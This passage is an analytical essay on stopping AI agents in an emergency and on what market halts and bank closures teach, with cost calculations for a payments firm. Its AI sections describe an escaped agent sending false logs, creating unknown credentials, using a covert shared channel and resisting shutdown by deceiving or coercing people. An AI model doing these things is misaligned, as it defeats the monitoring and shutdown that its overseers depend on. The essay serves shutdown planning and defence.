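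Each level also has narrow and broad options. A network operator could temporarily block one internet address, or cut the connections between many addresses. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, blocking their address or their access to the model may be enough. An agent that has escaped without its operator's knowledge may require several broader measures at once and more coordination.

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) explains why the narrowest useful way to stop an AI agent is often to revoke its credentials. The model only produces output, such as a request to send money, and an ordinary program carries out the request using credentials that somebody has given it. Revoking them therefore works whatever the model writes. Perez lists six places to interrupt an agent: the model, the program's connections to outside services, the server that runs the program, the servers that run the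 model, the processors, and the power supply. The model's provider normally controls the model and its servers, while the firm using the agent controls the connections. The engineer can cancel the flagged agent's credentials herself, but if the firm rents its model, she would have to ask the provider to stop the model.

People can sometimes protect the target of an attack before they know its source. In July 2026, the AI company Hugging Face stopped an intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. The agents had been communicating through a shared store of software components they were supposed to read but not change. Perez notes that this channel was another place where people could have interrupted the agents, in addition to the six he lists. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* suggests tracing a runaway system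 through its internet address, but acknowledges that finding every copy could be effectively impossible.

The switch must also verify that a command comes from the owner. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger told it to. The stranger had only changed his display name to match the owner's.

### What keeps running after a stop

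Stopping an agent at any one of Perez's six places leaves something running. If the provider stops the model, the program may still carry out instructions it has already received. If the firm cuts off one service, the program may try another route. Cutting the power may destroy the logs that investigators need, and it doesn't reverse payments already sent.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* distinguishes stopping a component from stopping the process it belongs to. Suppose the flagged agent has added a thief's account to the list of approved suppliers. If the engineer stops only that agent, the other 299 will keep paying the thief, even though they are working correctly. She also has to correct the list and ask the bank to hold any payments already in its queue.

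She also needs to know whether the agent will stop in a safe state. The European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to halt high-risk AI systems in a safe state, but as Perez points out, whether an agent has reached one depends on at what point someone stopped it and what they preserved. Machinery standards distinguish an immediate power cut from a controlled stop, in which the machine comes to rest before the power goes off. The engineer faces the same choice when an agent is halfway through paying a batch of 10,000 wages. If she cuts it off immediately, clerks will have to work out who has been paid. If she lets it finish, the records will be complete, but a thief will have a few more minutes to act. She can avoid much of this trade-off if the bank will hold the money while the agent finishes its records.

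### A ladder from monitoring to the power grid

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), sets out six levels of response to an AI system that has escaped control.

| Rung | Who acts | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detection and monitoring | Developer or firm using the AI | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching carefully |
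| 2. Voluntary disconnection from the network, or revoking credentials | Developer or cloud provider | The agent has credentials or accounts that nobody knows about |
| 3. Shutting down the model | Developer | Copies are running on computers the developer doesn't control |
| 4. Shutting down the data centre | Data centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
| 5. Compulsory disconnection from the network | Network companies and data centre landlords | Many companies must act, and one missed connection is a problem |
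| 6. Cutting grid power | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the agent uses computers abroad |

Cutting the power comes last because it is the least precise and most damaging measure, and in the United States legal obstacles would probably make it slow.

In the white paper's example, a mid-sized firm licenses an advanced model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it in a rented part of a data centre. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and begins extracting payments disguised as consulting fees. Three rungs fail before anyone calls the data centre. Monitoring fails because the agent gives the firm false logs. Revoking credentials fails because the agent has created more of them, and nobody has a full list. The model's developer can't help because the licence gave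 it no control over the adapted version.

If each of the first five rungs failed half the time for unrelated reasons, all five would fail in about 3% of emergencies. But Colgan and colleagues warn that a capable system could cause several failures at once by deceiving, persuading or coercing the people who would order the shutdown. Five rungs offer much less protection against such a system than that calculation suggests.

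### Accidents and adversaries

The right brake also depends on whether anything is trying to defeat it. For accidents, such as agents triggering one another in a loop, Gruetzemacher favours circuit breakers that reset quickly. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes such breakers for markets where AI agents trade with one another. The mildest would raise transaction costs or limit how often unusually fast agents can make requests, and the strongest would pause all non-essential agents.

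Gruetzemacher would have more senior people authorise each further step against an adversary. He sorts the measures into three classes. Class 0 affects at most one data centre, Class 1 closes groups of data centres or parts of the network, and Class 2 shuts down critical infrastructure such as power. He suggests using a class only when the incident threatens roughly as much damage as the measures would do.

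That break-even rule assumes that the threat is certainly real and that the stop works perfectly. If the threat has a 10% chance of being real and the stop would prevent 80% of the harm, the harm has to be 12.5 times the damage done by stopping to break even. Gruetzemacher partly allows for this by requiring very high confidence before anybody uses Class 2 measures, though he admits that reaching it may take time.

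He also doesn't say how responders would tell an accident from an adversary, which the engineer can't do at four o'clock. One compromise is to stop the agents automatically, as for an accident, but restart them only after a person has seen evidence that the threat is gone, as for an adversary. The disadvantage is that a false alarm would keep the agents stopped for longer.

Gruetzemacher would also design circuit breakers to disconnect the system if somebody tampers with them. That suits a payment system, which can be offline for an hour, but it could kill a patient who depends on a hospital pump.

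### Three stops for the payments firm

Suppose that a real threat has a 60% chance of being confined to the flagged agent, in which case it would do $1 billion of harm, and a 40% chance of having reached all 300, in which case it would do $11 billion. The average is still $5 billion. The engineer has three options:

- Stopping the flagged agent costs $1 million. It prevents 80% of the harm if the threat is confined to that agent and none if it isn't.
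- Capping payments means holding everything above $5,000 for a manual check. Most wages go out, but many suppliers have to wait, at a cost of $30 million over the weekend. The cap prevents half the harm in either case, since a thief can still steal in small amounts.
- Stopping everything costs $200 million and prevents 80% of the harm in either case.

The table gives the expected loss from each choice, in millions of dollars.

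| Probability that the threat is real | Do nothing | Stop one agent | Cap all payments | Stop everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50 | 46 | 55 | 210 |
| 5% | 250 | 227 | 155 | 250 |
| 10% | 500 | 453 | 280 | 300 |
| 20% | 1,000 | 905 | 530 | 400 |

Stopping one agent is the best of these choices when the probability is between about 0.2% and 1.4%. The cap is best from there to about 11%, and stopping everything is best above that. The 5% break-even probability given earlier compared stopping everything only with doing nothing. At 10%, stopping everything is much better than doing nothing but slightly worse than the cap.

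To decide whether to take a broader measure, she should compare the extra cost with the extra harm she expects to prevent. Going from the cap to a full stop costs another $170 million and prevents another $1.5 billion in harm if the threat is real, so it is worthwhile if the probability of a real threat is above $170 million / $1.5 billion, or about 11%. She can also stop the flagged agent and cap the others, which adds only $1 million to the cost and raises the threshold for a full stop to about 13%.

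These thresholds depend heavily on the 40% chance that the trouble has spread. That chance would be higher if the cause were a doctored invoice that other agents had also read, and lower if it were a stolen password that works for only one agent.

### When to go wide first

In the table, the engineer chooses only once. She could instead stop the flagged agent, watch the others, and stop everything if they also start making strange payments. Whether this is better than stopping everything immediately depends on how much extra harm a widespread threat would do before she stops the other agents.

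Suppose the threat has a 20% chance of being real and an 8% chance of being both real and widespread. If the delay allows $500 million of extra harm, starting with the narrow stop has an expected loss of $257 million, compared with $400 million for stopping everything immediately. If the delay allows $3 billion, the expected loss of starting narrow rises to $457 million, and she should have stopped everything immediately.

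The two choices are equal when the extra harm is about $2.3 billion. If losses are $100 million in the first 15 minutes and double in each 15 minutes after that, the total reaches that figure after about 69 minutes. If the probability of a real threat is 50%, the figure falls to about $800 million, and she has 47 minutes.

A thief who sees one agent stop knows that somebody has noticed. He may then take as much as he can through the other agents, and the damage could pass $2.3 billion before the engineer sees the second alarm.

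Pausing all the agents for an hour, at a cost of $10 million, may be better than either choice. If checking during that hour shows how far the trouble has spread, she can then restart all the agents, all but one, or none, and the expected loss is about $226 million. She can't watch paused agents for strange payments, so she would have to rely on their records and on calls to customers. But when harm grows quickly, it is often safer to stop all the agents first and narrow the stop as evidence arrives.

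Widening a narrow stop would be justified if the harm continues after it, other agents turn out to share the cause, the owner of the narrow switch can't be reached, or the harm is growing faster than people can test smaller measures.

### Making a wide stop cheaper

The engineer would need less evidence for a wide stop if the stop did less damage. In *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, McEachran (2026) advises organisations to plan for an AI shutdown. At the payments firm, a plan might combine separated groups of agents, an older model and clerks who can run payroll by hand.

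Suppose the firm has a fallback that can pay wages without its main agents, though suppliers still have to wait. A weekend stop then costs $80 million instead of $200 million, a saving of $120 million. If the fallback costs $15 million a year for servers, staff and drills, it pays for itself as long as the firm expects at least one weekend stop every eight years. It also lowers the probability at which a full stop is better than the cap, from about 11% to about 3%, so the firm could stop earlier in an emergency when it would otherwise hesitate.

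Separation makes narrow stops more reliable. The firm could divide its agents into ten groups of 30, each with its own credentials and supplier list, so that a thief who corrupts one list reaches only a tenth of the customers. *Distributional AGI Safety* proposes something similar for agent markets, in which an agent that runs code could not directly call one that retrieves data, but would have to send its request through a monitored and deliberately slow gateway. Separation therefore slows work every day, and the firm must also pay to keep ten lists up to date. If all ten groups use the same model, separation also does little against a flaw in that model.

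An older version of the model is cheaper to keep ready than a team of clerks, and it can already do most of the work. But it may be vulnerable to the same doctored invoice, and if both versions come from the same provider, one outage could disable them both. The firm also has to keep the older version compatible with its current software, and the provider may want to retire it.

Clerks are the most independent of the three fallbacks and probably the most expensive. They are also slow, so the firm would have to decide in advance whose wages they pay first. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* warns that spare capacity can make a stop harder as well as easier. Extra copies of a dangerous process may keep a service running, but they also give responders more to shut down.

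A fallback that nobody has tried may not work, so the firm should run one payroll each quarter without the main agents, which would also test the brake. *AGENTSAFE* (2025), a framework for governing AI agents, recommends a range of measures between allowing an action and killing the agent, with formal guarantees of how quickly they work. In its example, a medical agent that tries to open patients' records without consent must be halted within 200 milliseconds at least 99.9% of the time. A firm that has only talked through a shutdown in a meeting has no basis for such a guarantee.

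### Restarting

Rules for stopping AI systems give little guidance on restarting them. Perez surveyed 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI, and none fully explained when a stopped system may resume. The engineer therefore has to write her own restart procedure, preferably before she needs it.

She should start with evidence about the cause. If a doctored invoice misled the agent, her team should find it, block the route it came through, and test it on an isolated copy of the repaired agent to confirm that the agent is no longer fooled. They should also replace every credential the agent could have read, correct the supplier list, and look for copies of the agent running elsewhere. *Distributional AGI Safety* would let a system resume fully once somebody has classified the problem and, if necessary, contained it. That may be enough after an accident, but not when an adversary is involved.

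The engineer can rarely be certain that the threat is gone, so she also has to decide how much doubt to accept. Suppose keeping the agents off on Monday as well would cost $100 million and prevent $4 billion of harm if the threat were still there. She should keep them off if the chance that it remains is above 2.5%.

After the repairs, she puts that chance at 10%. She restarts three agents with small payments and expects that any remaining threat would have a 50% chance of becoming apparent each hour. Each hour without trouble therefore halves the odds that the threat remains. The chance falls to 2.7% after two clean hours and 1.4% after three, so she can bring back the others. At 1.4%, the $5,000 cap is still just worth its cost, so she should keep it for now.

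This test works for a fault that keeps occurring, but an adversary might wait until all 300 agents are running. If it is certain to stay quiet during the trial, the chance is still 10% after three clean hours. A trial therefore can't replace evidence about the cause.

The firm could restart in four stages. Gruetzemacher recommends a "safe mode" for diagnosis. American officials reopened banks in stages in 1933, starting with the soundest.

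| Stage | What runs | When to go on | When to go back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe mode | Agents draft payments and clerks send them | The team has removed the cause and replaced the credentials | A draft names an account that isn't on the corrected list |
| Trial | Three agents, with payments up to $5,000 | Three clean hours | Any unexplained payment |
| Capped service | All 300 agents, with larger payments checked by hand | One clean day | Any unexplained payment, or records that differ from the bank's |
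| Full service | All 300 agents without the cap | | A new alarm that meets the firm's normal trigger |

The firm should agree on the conditions for stopping again before it restarts anything, because managers will be reluctant to interrupt wage payments a second time once they resume. The monitor may also need adjusting, because agents clearing a backlog will work at full capacity for hours, and it could wrongly flag this as an attack.

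A stop also needs a time limit. Perez cites American environmental law, which lets the regulator issue an emergency order for up to 60 days when going to court is not feasible. Sixty days would be far too long for a payment system. On the firm's cost sheet, costs rise so steeply after the first day that the engineer should review the stop after an hour and then at least once a day.

When the time limit expires, somebody should have to either renew the stop and give reasons or move to the next stage. The agents should not restart automatically, because an adversary could wait for the deadline. If nobody can show after several reviews that the old system is safe, the firm can stop trying to clear it and rebuild the service on new servers with new credentials. Gruetzemacher expects replacing the affected infrastructure to give almost complete confidence that the threat is gone, though the cost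 could be enormous for anything larger than a single firm.

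## What trading halts and bank closures have shown

Exchanges and governments have been stopping markets and banks for more than a century, for periods ranging from five seconds to four months. These stops offer evidence on whether a pause calms people and what has to change before a restart, questions the payments firm's engineer could answer only with invented figures. Trading is easier to stop than most things, because an investor who can't sell a share on Monday usually still owns it on Tuesday, though its price may be lower and she may have needed the money.

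### The case for a pause

American exchanges adopted circuit breakers after 19 October 1987, when the Dow Jones index of leading shares fell 22.6%. President Reagan appointed a task force to find out why, and the Brady Report (Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms, 1988) traced much of the selling to a few institutions that used portfolio insurance, a strategy of selling mechanically as prices fell. Three of them sold just under $2 billion of shares that day, and three sold index futures (contracts that follow the price of the whole market) worth another $2.8 billion.

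The task force expected a halt to give brokers and clearing houses, which guarantee trades, time to collect what they were owed and check that everyone was solvent. This mattered because some clearing houses had paid late on 20 October, and rumours of failures had made lenders cautious. The exchange could also use the halt to publish how far sell orders exceeded buy orders, which might attract investors looking for a bargain. A known limit on trading would also discourage strategies, such as portfolio insurance, that depend on always finding a buyer.

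The task force answered critics of planned halts by saying that a violent market stops anyway. In 1987 the New York exchange's order system clogged, telephone lines jammed and some dealers stopped responding. The task force called these "the unavoidable circuit breakers of chaos and system failure" and thought a planned halt would be better. The unplanned halts also showed how stopping one market can hurt another. Traders normally bought futures when they were cheap and sold the matching shares, but they couldn't do this without the order system. With those buyers gone, futures fell well below the value of the shares, which pushed share prices down further.

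Buyers disappear in a crash because both main ways of placing an order become risky when orders flood in. A market order trades at whatever price is available when it arrives, and by then the price may have moved 10%. A limit order trades only at a stated price or better, but it may find a seller only because worse news has made that price a bad bargain. Cautious buyers therefore stay away just when sellers need them. *Transactional Risk, Market Crashes, and the Role of Circuit Breakers* (Greenwald and Stein, 1991) models this problem and finds that large surges in volume push prices far from where fully informed traders would set them. A well-designed halt may help by giving buyers more information before they commit.

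A newer argument compares a falling market to a run on a bank. An investor who wants to keep her shares may sell because she expects others to sell first, and each sale seems to confirm the fear. *Circuit breakers and market runs* (Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter, 2024) treats circuit breakers as a way to stop such runs, shows how to calibrate them, and identifies conditions in which they do more harm than good. Kyle and Obizhaeva give some indirect support for slowing trading. Prices in 1987 and in a 2010 crash fell somewhat more than their theory predicted from the amount sold, possibly because people sold too quickly, while prices in 1929 fell somewhat less, possibly because selling was slower.

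### How a halt can speed up a fall

Suppose a pension fund has to raise $10 million by the end of the day and plans to sell $2 million of shares an hour to avoid pushing the price down. The market has already fallen 5%, and the exchange will halt trading if the fall reaches 7%. If the fund keeps to its plan, it may be unable to sell the rest in time, so it sells everything immediately. Other funds do the same. Their sales push the market closer to the 7% limit, which gives everyone who hasn't sold a stronger reason to hurry.

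This is the magnet effect. *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (Subrahmanyam, 1994) showed how it can make prices more variable. The paper also considers a halt that covers both a main market and a smaller one. Traders who fear being shut out move to the smaller market before the halt starts, so prices become steadier in the main market and more variable in the smaller one. An official who looked only at the main market would therefore think the halt was working.

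If a halt comes before a pension fund has finished selling, the fund may miss a payment or have to sell other assets, which spreads the fall in prices. Moser (1990), writing for the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, made a related objection to halts in futures trading. Institutions use futures to reduce their exposure to a falling market, and a halt takes away that protection when they most want it.

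The magnet effect depends on how close the threshold is and how much prices are moving. If prices follow a random walk with no trend, the probability that they reach a threshold before the end of the day is

2 × Φ(−d / σ).

Here d is the distance to the threshold, σ is the standard deviation of the price change expected over the rest of the day, and Φ is the normal cumulative distribution function. In the table, nervous selling doubles σ from 1.5% to 3%.

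| Distance to the threshold | Chance of reaching it, σ = 1.5% | Chance of reaching it, σ = 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 percentage points | 18% | 50% |
| 6 percentage points | under 0.01% | 5% |

When the threshold is two points away, the extra selling makes an otherwise unlikely closure as likely as not, but a closure remains unlikely at six points.

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) describes how a circuit breaker can lower prices even if nobody needs cash. In its model, two groups of investors disagree about what the market will be worth at the end of the day, and how much they disagree changes at random. The optimists borrow from the pessimists to buy more shares. If the price falls by a set percentage, the exchange closes for the rest of the day.

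A closure is dangerous for anyone in debt, because a borrower who can't sell as prices fall may end up owing more than she owns. The investors in the model won't accept any chance of ruin, so the optimists have to repay their loans before the market closes. To do that, they must sell shares to the pessimists, who will buy only at a price they consider fair.

Suppose there are 100 shares that opened at $95, and a circuit breaker closes the market if the price falls 7%, to about $88. After some mildly bad news, an optimist who holds 60 shares and owes $1,000 thinks each share is worth $97, while a pessimist thinks each is worth $88. In an open market the price might settle at $92. But if the optimist expects a closure, she has to sell about 11 shares to repay her debt, and the pessimist won't pay more than $88. Her sale then closes the market, which the news alone would not have done.

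As prices in the model approach the circuit breaker's threshold, they become much more volatile and more likely to fall sharply, and trading surges. In an early version, Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017) also found that the breaker lowers share prices in general. According to an abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Are “circuit breakers” overrated?* (2023), a breaker harms investors when it prevents them from sharing risks but can help them when it prevents irrational speculation.

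The model's result depends heavily on investors refusing to accept any chance of ruin, much as Weitzman's theorem about catastrophes depended on a similar assumption. Real investors carry debts through every night and weekend, when they can't sell either, so the true effect is presumably milder than the model's. However, Chen and colleagues report that market data support their predictions. Another theoretical paper, *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, finds that triggering a halt at a set level of volatility, instead of a set price, would weaken the magnet effect.

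### Five seconds in May 2010

In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. Between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m., a fund manager's program sold about 35,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 index of large companies. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that investors cutting their holdings sold a net 80,000 contracts in those 13 minutes, while those adding to theirs bought only 50,000.

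Then the price fell by 12.75 points, a little over 1%, in about half a second. Duffy (2010), testifying to the US Senate for the exchange operator CME Group, said that the sale of only 1,100 contracts caused the fall. CME's computers automatically paused trading for five seconds, during which traders could still enter, change or cancel orders. When trading resumed, prices stabilised and began to rise.

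CME Group (2010) credited the pause with bringing in buyers and starting the recovery. The company was assessing its own brake, but the timing supports its claim. The price had been falling for many minutes and turned around within seconds of the pause. The fund manager's program also kept selling until 2:51, so the recovery can't have come from the largest seller stopping. But the market was still fragile. FIA's *Special report CFTC and SEC hold first meeting joint advisory committee* notes that the gap between buying and selling prices soon returned to normal, but far fewer orders were waiting to trade than before.

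Individual shares had no such pause. Some collapsed after the futures had begun to recover, and a few briefly traded for a penny. Within weeks, American regulators approved a breaker that would halt trading in a share on every exchange for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes (CNNMoney, *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'*, 2010).

### Brakes that missed, and brakes that multiplied

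The new rule did little to protect the trading firm Knight Capital from its own software. In late July 2012 Knight installed new code on seven of its eight servers but missed the eighth, which still had an unused program on it. On 1 August new orders triggered that program, which began buying and selling without keeping track of what it had already done. In about 45 minutes Knight made more than four million trades in 154 stocks and lost over $460 million.

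A breaker triggered by price moves isn't designed to catch this kind of fault. Most of the shares did not move far enough to trigger it, and Knight was losing money on small differences between its buying and selling prices, millions of times. A limit on the firm's own losses or holdings would have been a better trigger, but no such limit cut off the faulty server. Knight's engineers made things worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which then started running the old program too.

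Three years later, the problem was too many halts. By then, American exchanges rejected trades outside a band around a share's recent average price, and halted trading in the share for five minutes if its price stayed at the edge of the band for 15 seconds. On 24 August 2015, the American market opened sharply lower after a steep fall in Chinese shares, and exchanges called 1,278 halts in 471 shares and funds.

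The halts spread through exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of shares. Dealers normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its basket by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. When exchanges halted some of the shares in a basket, or had not yet opened them, dealers could no longer tell what the fund was worth or protect themselves while trading it, and many withdrew. Some funds' prices then fell far below the value of their holdings, which led to more halts. Each halt was narrow and short, and may have looked sensible to anyone watching a single share, but together they removed the information that traders needed to bring prices back into line.

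### China in 2016 and America in 2020

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker on 1 January 2016. If the CSI 300 index of large companies fell 5%, trading stopped for 15 minutes, and if it fell 7%, the market closed for the day. On 4 January, the first trading day, the index had fallen 5% by early afternoon, and it fell to the 7% limit less than ten minutes after trading resumed. On 7 January it fell 5% within 15 minutes of the opening and reached the 7% limit almost immediately after the halt, so the market was open for less than 15 minutes in all. The authorities suspended the circuit breaker that evening.

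Wang, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, studied both days and the spillovers between the two main classes of Chinese shares. They concluded that the breaker failed to stabilise the market and delayed price discovery, the process by which trading brings prices into line with what people know. The two-point gap between the thresholds is an obvious possible cause. After the first halt, anyone who wanted to sell that day knew that a small further fall would prevent them from selling.

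The American thresholds are further apart. Under rules in force since 2013, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 stops trading for 15 minutes, a 13% fall stops it for another 15, and a 20% fall closes the market for the day. As the pandemic spread in March 2020, the index reached the first threshold on four days.

| Date | Time trading stopped | Fall by the end of the day |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 | 7.6% |
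| 12 March | 9:35 | 9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 | 12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56 | 5.2% |

The index never fell by 13%, although it came close on 16 March. The market reopened each time without the rush to the second threshold seen in China, which supporters of halts can cite as evidence. But on three of the four days it closed lower than when the halt began, so the pause did not persuade investors that prices had fallen far enough. On 16 March, most of the fall before the halt happened overnight and the halt came within seconds of the opening, so the magnet effect can hardly explain it.

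Wide gaps between thresholds may work where narrow ones fail, which would fit the theory, but the two episodes also differed in other ways that could have affected what happened after trading resumed. Chinese investors in January 2016 had no experience with the breaker, and many expected a ban on sales by large shareholders to end that week. In March 2020 the US Federal Reserve was cutting interest rates and lending heavily.

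### Comparing a halt with no halt

Nobody can observe what the market would have done on 12 March 2020 without a halt. Circuit breakers trip only after prices fall sharply, and such falls sometimes reverse and sometimes continue. So neither a rebound nor a further fall after a halt shows whether the halt worked.

The American market-wide circuit breaker tripped only once between its introduction in 1988 and the end of 2019. UK Government's *Stock market circuit breakers*, a review of the evidence, pointed out that breakers trip too rarely for reliable tests and may affect prices even when they don't trip. Before-and-after comparisons miss this second effect. If a breaker makes investors sell early on a day when the index falls 6%, too little to trip the breaker, the day still counts as one without a halt.

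The same problem makes it hard to measure the magnet effect. Prices near a threshold are usually volatile, because volatility brought them there. A convincing test would compare days that were equally bad but differed in how close the threshold was, or compare markets with and without a threshold.

One of the better comparisons is *Stock Market Crashes and the Performance of Circuit Breakers* (1993), which studied a small stock market that used circuit breakers during the October 1987 crash. The breakers reduced the initial price loss and left a smaller surplus of sell orders at the next day's opening, but did not affect prices in the long run. However, selling was heaviest in large companies and in shares that usually move more than the market, so the halted shares may have differed from the rest.

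Most theoretical work finds that halts delay price changes, according to the MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy, though some models show benefits from limiting prices. A delay may still be useful, because the Brady Report's first reason for a halt was to let brokers and clearing houses settle their debts, and a halt could do that without changing prices. Researchers who look only at prices would miss this benefit. To measure it, they would have to estimate how many bankruptcies the halt prevented.

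### Closing for days or months

The need to read an order book can't justify a closure that lasts days. People expect someone to act during that time, and the results depend heavily on the action.

Hong Kong closed its stock and futures exchanges for four days after the crash of 19 October 1987. When they reopened the following Monday, the Hang Seng index fell by a third in one day. Prices had not yet reflected a week of bad news, and foreign investors had been waiting to sell. The closure gave officials and banks time to arrange a HK$2 billion loan for the company that guaranteed futures trades, because many losing traders could not or would not honour theirs. This helped the people running the market more than the investors who had been unable to sell. Over the whole of October, Hong Kong shares lost about 46%, compared with about 42% in Australia, which stayed open. The comparison is crude,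 but it suggests that the closure changed the timing of the losses more than their size.

The New York Stock Exchange closed for longer in 1914 and restarted more easily. As war began in Europe, European investors wanted to sell their American shares and take the money home in gold. The exchange closed on 31 July and did not resume trading in shares until 12 December. Meanwhile, brokers traded in the street outside, a satellite market of the kind Subrahmanyam later described.

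The United States used those months to make cash easier to get. A law of 1908 allowed the government to issue emergency currency in a panic. It would have expired on 30 June 1914, a month before the exchange closed, but Congress had extended it for a year while the new Federal Reserve was being organised. The Treasury issued about $386 million under the law. In *Why Did FDR's Bank Holiday Succeed?*, an article about a later crisis, the economic historian William Silber (2009) credits this currency with defusing the crisis of 1914. It could work because, as an old banker's saying goes, people who know they can get their money are less eager to have it. By December prices on the exchange were slightly above those of late July.

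### Why the 1933 bank holiday worked

In February 1933 the governor of Michigan closed every bank in the state to save one large Detroit bank from failing. People elsewhere took this as evidence that their own banks were unsafe and rushed to withdraw cash. Currency held by the public rose from $5.47 billion on 8 February to $7.25 billion on 8 March. By early March, every state had restricted its banks in some way.

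President Roosevelt then closed all the banks. From Monday 6 March, for the first time, nobody in the United States could legally make a payment through a bank. He planned to reopen the banks after four days, but extended the closure until the next week. On Sunday 12 March he explained the plan on the radio, and the first banks reopened the next morning. Depositors queued to put money in. By the end of the month, the public had returned $1.18 billion, two-thirds of the cash it had taken out since early February. When the stock exchange reopened on 15 March, the Dow rose 15.34%.

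Michigan had also closed its banks, so a closure by itself can't explain the difference. Silber argues that the crucial changes came from the Emergency Banking Act, which Congress passed on 9 March, and from what officials did with it:

- The Federal Reserve could now issue emergency currency against almost any asset a bank owned, instead of being limited by its stock of gold.
- A federal agency, the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, could put capital into weak banks.
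- The Treasury would license only banks it considered sound, starting in the 12 cities with Federal Reserve banks, then in other cities with clearing houses, and then elsewhere.
- Roosevelt promised the regional Federal Reserve banks that he would ask Congress to cover any losses on their emergency loans, so they had less reason to refuse a bank in need.

In Silber's view, these measures together amounted to an unlimited guarantee of deposits in the banks that reopened. The guarantee was not in any law, but the New York Times reported that bankers believed the government guaranteed these deposits morally, if not officially. Most Americans did not read the Times, and Roosevelt's radio address probably reached them instead. Silber thinks the speech worked because people who understood banking could see that there was money to back it.

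Other historians doubt parts of this account. Barrie Wigmore pointed out that officials could not have examined thousands of banks in a week and had no standards for deciding which should reopen. With Peter Temin, he argued that share prices recovered because Roosevelt let the dollar fall in value, and that the bank holiday mattered little. Silber replies that they overlooked the rise on 15 March, which was about twice the normal variation in prices over eight trading days. But that rise doesn't show how much the guarantee mattered, because investors had learned other things since 3 March, including news of new controls on gold. The returned cash is better evidence for Silber, because a falling dollar gives people no obvious reason to take dollars back to a bank.

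If Wigmore is right about the inspections, the licences were partly a bluff. But the guarantee made the inspections less important to depositors, because the Federal Reserve would supply cash to a licensed bank whether or not it was sound. In the end the banks needed very little of the new currency.

The holiday was also much less successful for depositors at the 4,215 banks, holding nearly $4 billion of deposits, that were still closed on 12 April. The comparison with Michigan is imperfect too, because people in other states could still withdraw their money during Michigan's closure, whereas nobody could during the national one. Still, the currency figures are hard to explain if people had returned to the same banks with the same backing.

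### Nickel in 2022

The London Metal Exchange (LME) halted nickel trading late and also took the more drastic step of cancelling completed trades. In March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, some firms that had bet on a lower nickel price bought nickel to limit their losses, which raised the price and increased the losses of others (a short squeeze). The table is based on *Final Notice* (2025), in which Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) fined the exchange. Times are in London.

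| Time | Price per tonne | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 7 March, 1:00 am | Just under $30,000 | Trading opens |
| 7 March, 6:59 pm | $50,300 | Electronic trading closes |
| 8 March, 4:49 am | $60,000 | Staff in Hong Kong switch off the price bands |
| 8 March, 5:44 am | $70,000 | Trading continues |
| 8 March, 6:08 am | $101,365 | The price peaks |
| 8 March, 8:15 am | Above $80,000 | The LME suspends nickel trading |

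The price bands were the exchange's automatic brake. They rejected orders too far from recent prices, but staff had learned to treat them as protection against typing errors and faulty software. When traders confirmed that they meant to pay $60,000, the night team in Hong Kong saw the bands as an obstacle, so it widened them and then turned them off. Nobody had told the team that the bands were also meant to slow genuine trading in an extreme market, or that senior managers in London had gone home worried. When managers suspended trading, the bands had been off for more than three hours, but those managers did not find out until about a day later.

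After suspending trading, the LME still had to decide what to do about the trades already made. Its clearing house collects deposits, called margin, to cover losses if a trader fails to pay. According to the Court of Appeal's *Elliott Associates LP v The London Metal Exchange* (2024), calculating margin from that morning's prices would have required members to deposit $19.75 billion at short notice, compared with a record $7.05 billion the day before. Staff expected at least five members to default. The clearing house would then have had to buy nickel to close out their positions, which could have raised the price again and caused more defaults.

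The exchange's managers considered these options in a meeting of 52 minutes:

- They could let the trades stand and collect the full margin, at the risk of multiple defaults.
- They could let the trades stand but calculate margin from the previous day's closing price. Members would then owe only $570 million more, but the clearing house would not have enough protection if they defaulted.
- They could change the prices of the trades, which would force people into bargains they had never agreed to.
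- They could cancel the trades.

The London Metal Exchange (LME) cancelled all nickel trades made since midnight because nobody could say exactly when the market had become disorderly. Its chief executive regarded the previous day's close as the last point at which the market was known to be orderly. Mining Weekly's *Hedge fund Elliott loses appeal against dismissal of LME nickel lawsuit* puts the value of the cancelled trades at $12 billion.

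The hedge fund Elliott had sold nickel at those high prices and said the cancellation cost it about $456 million in profits. It sued, as did the trading firm Jane Street, which argued that people should be able to trust trades they make in good faith. *London Metal Exchange Triumphs in Lawsuit Over Canceled Nickel Trades* (Tobin and Desai, 2023) reports that both firms lost in the High Court. Elliott also lost its appeal, and London Metal Exchange's *Judicial review* records that in January 2025 the Supreme Court refused to hear a further one. Other firms then dropped their claims.

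The judges had to decide whether the exchange acted lawfully and rationally, an easier standard to meet than making the best choice. They accepted that the exchange had to act within hours. Jane Street's objection still makes economic sense. In a squeeze, someone who sells at $100,000 supplies the nickel contracts that desperate buyers need. If sellers expect the exchange to cancel their best trades, fewer of them will sell next time, and the price may go higher.

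Two months after the last court decision, the regulator, the FCA, fined the LME £9,245,900, after a 30% discount for settling early. The courts had considered the emergency decision, while the FCA examined how the exchange had prepared in the years before it. The FCA found that the exchange had failed to train its staff, had no rule requiring them to call a manager before turning off the bands, and had told the market nothing about some of the bands. Nickel trading resumed on 16 March, and returned to Asian hours a year later.

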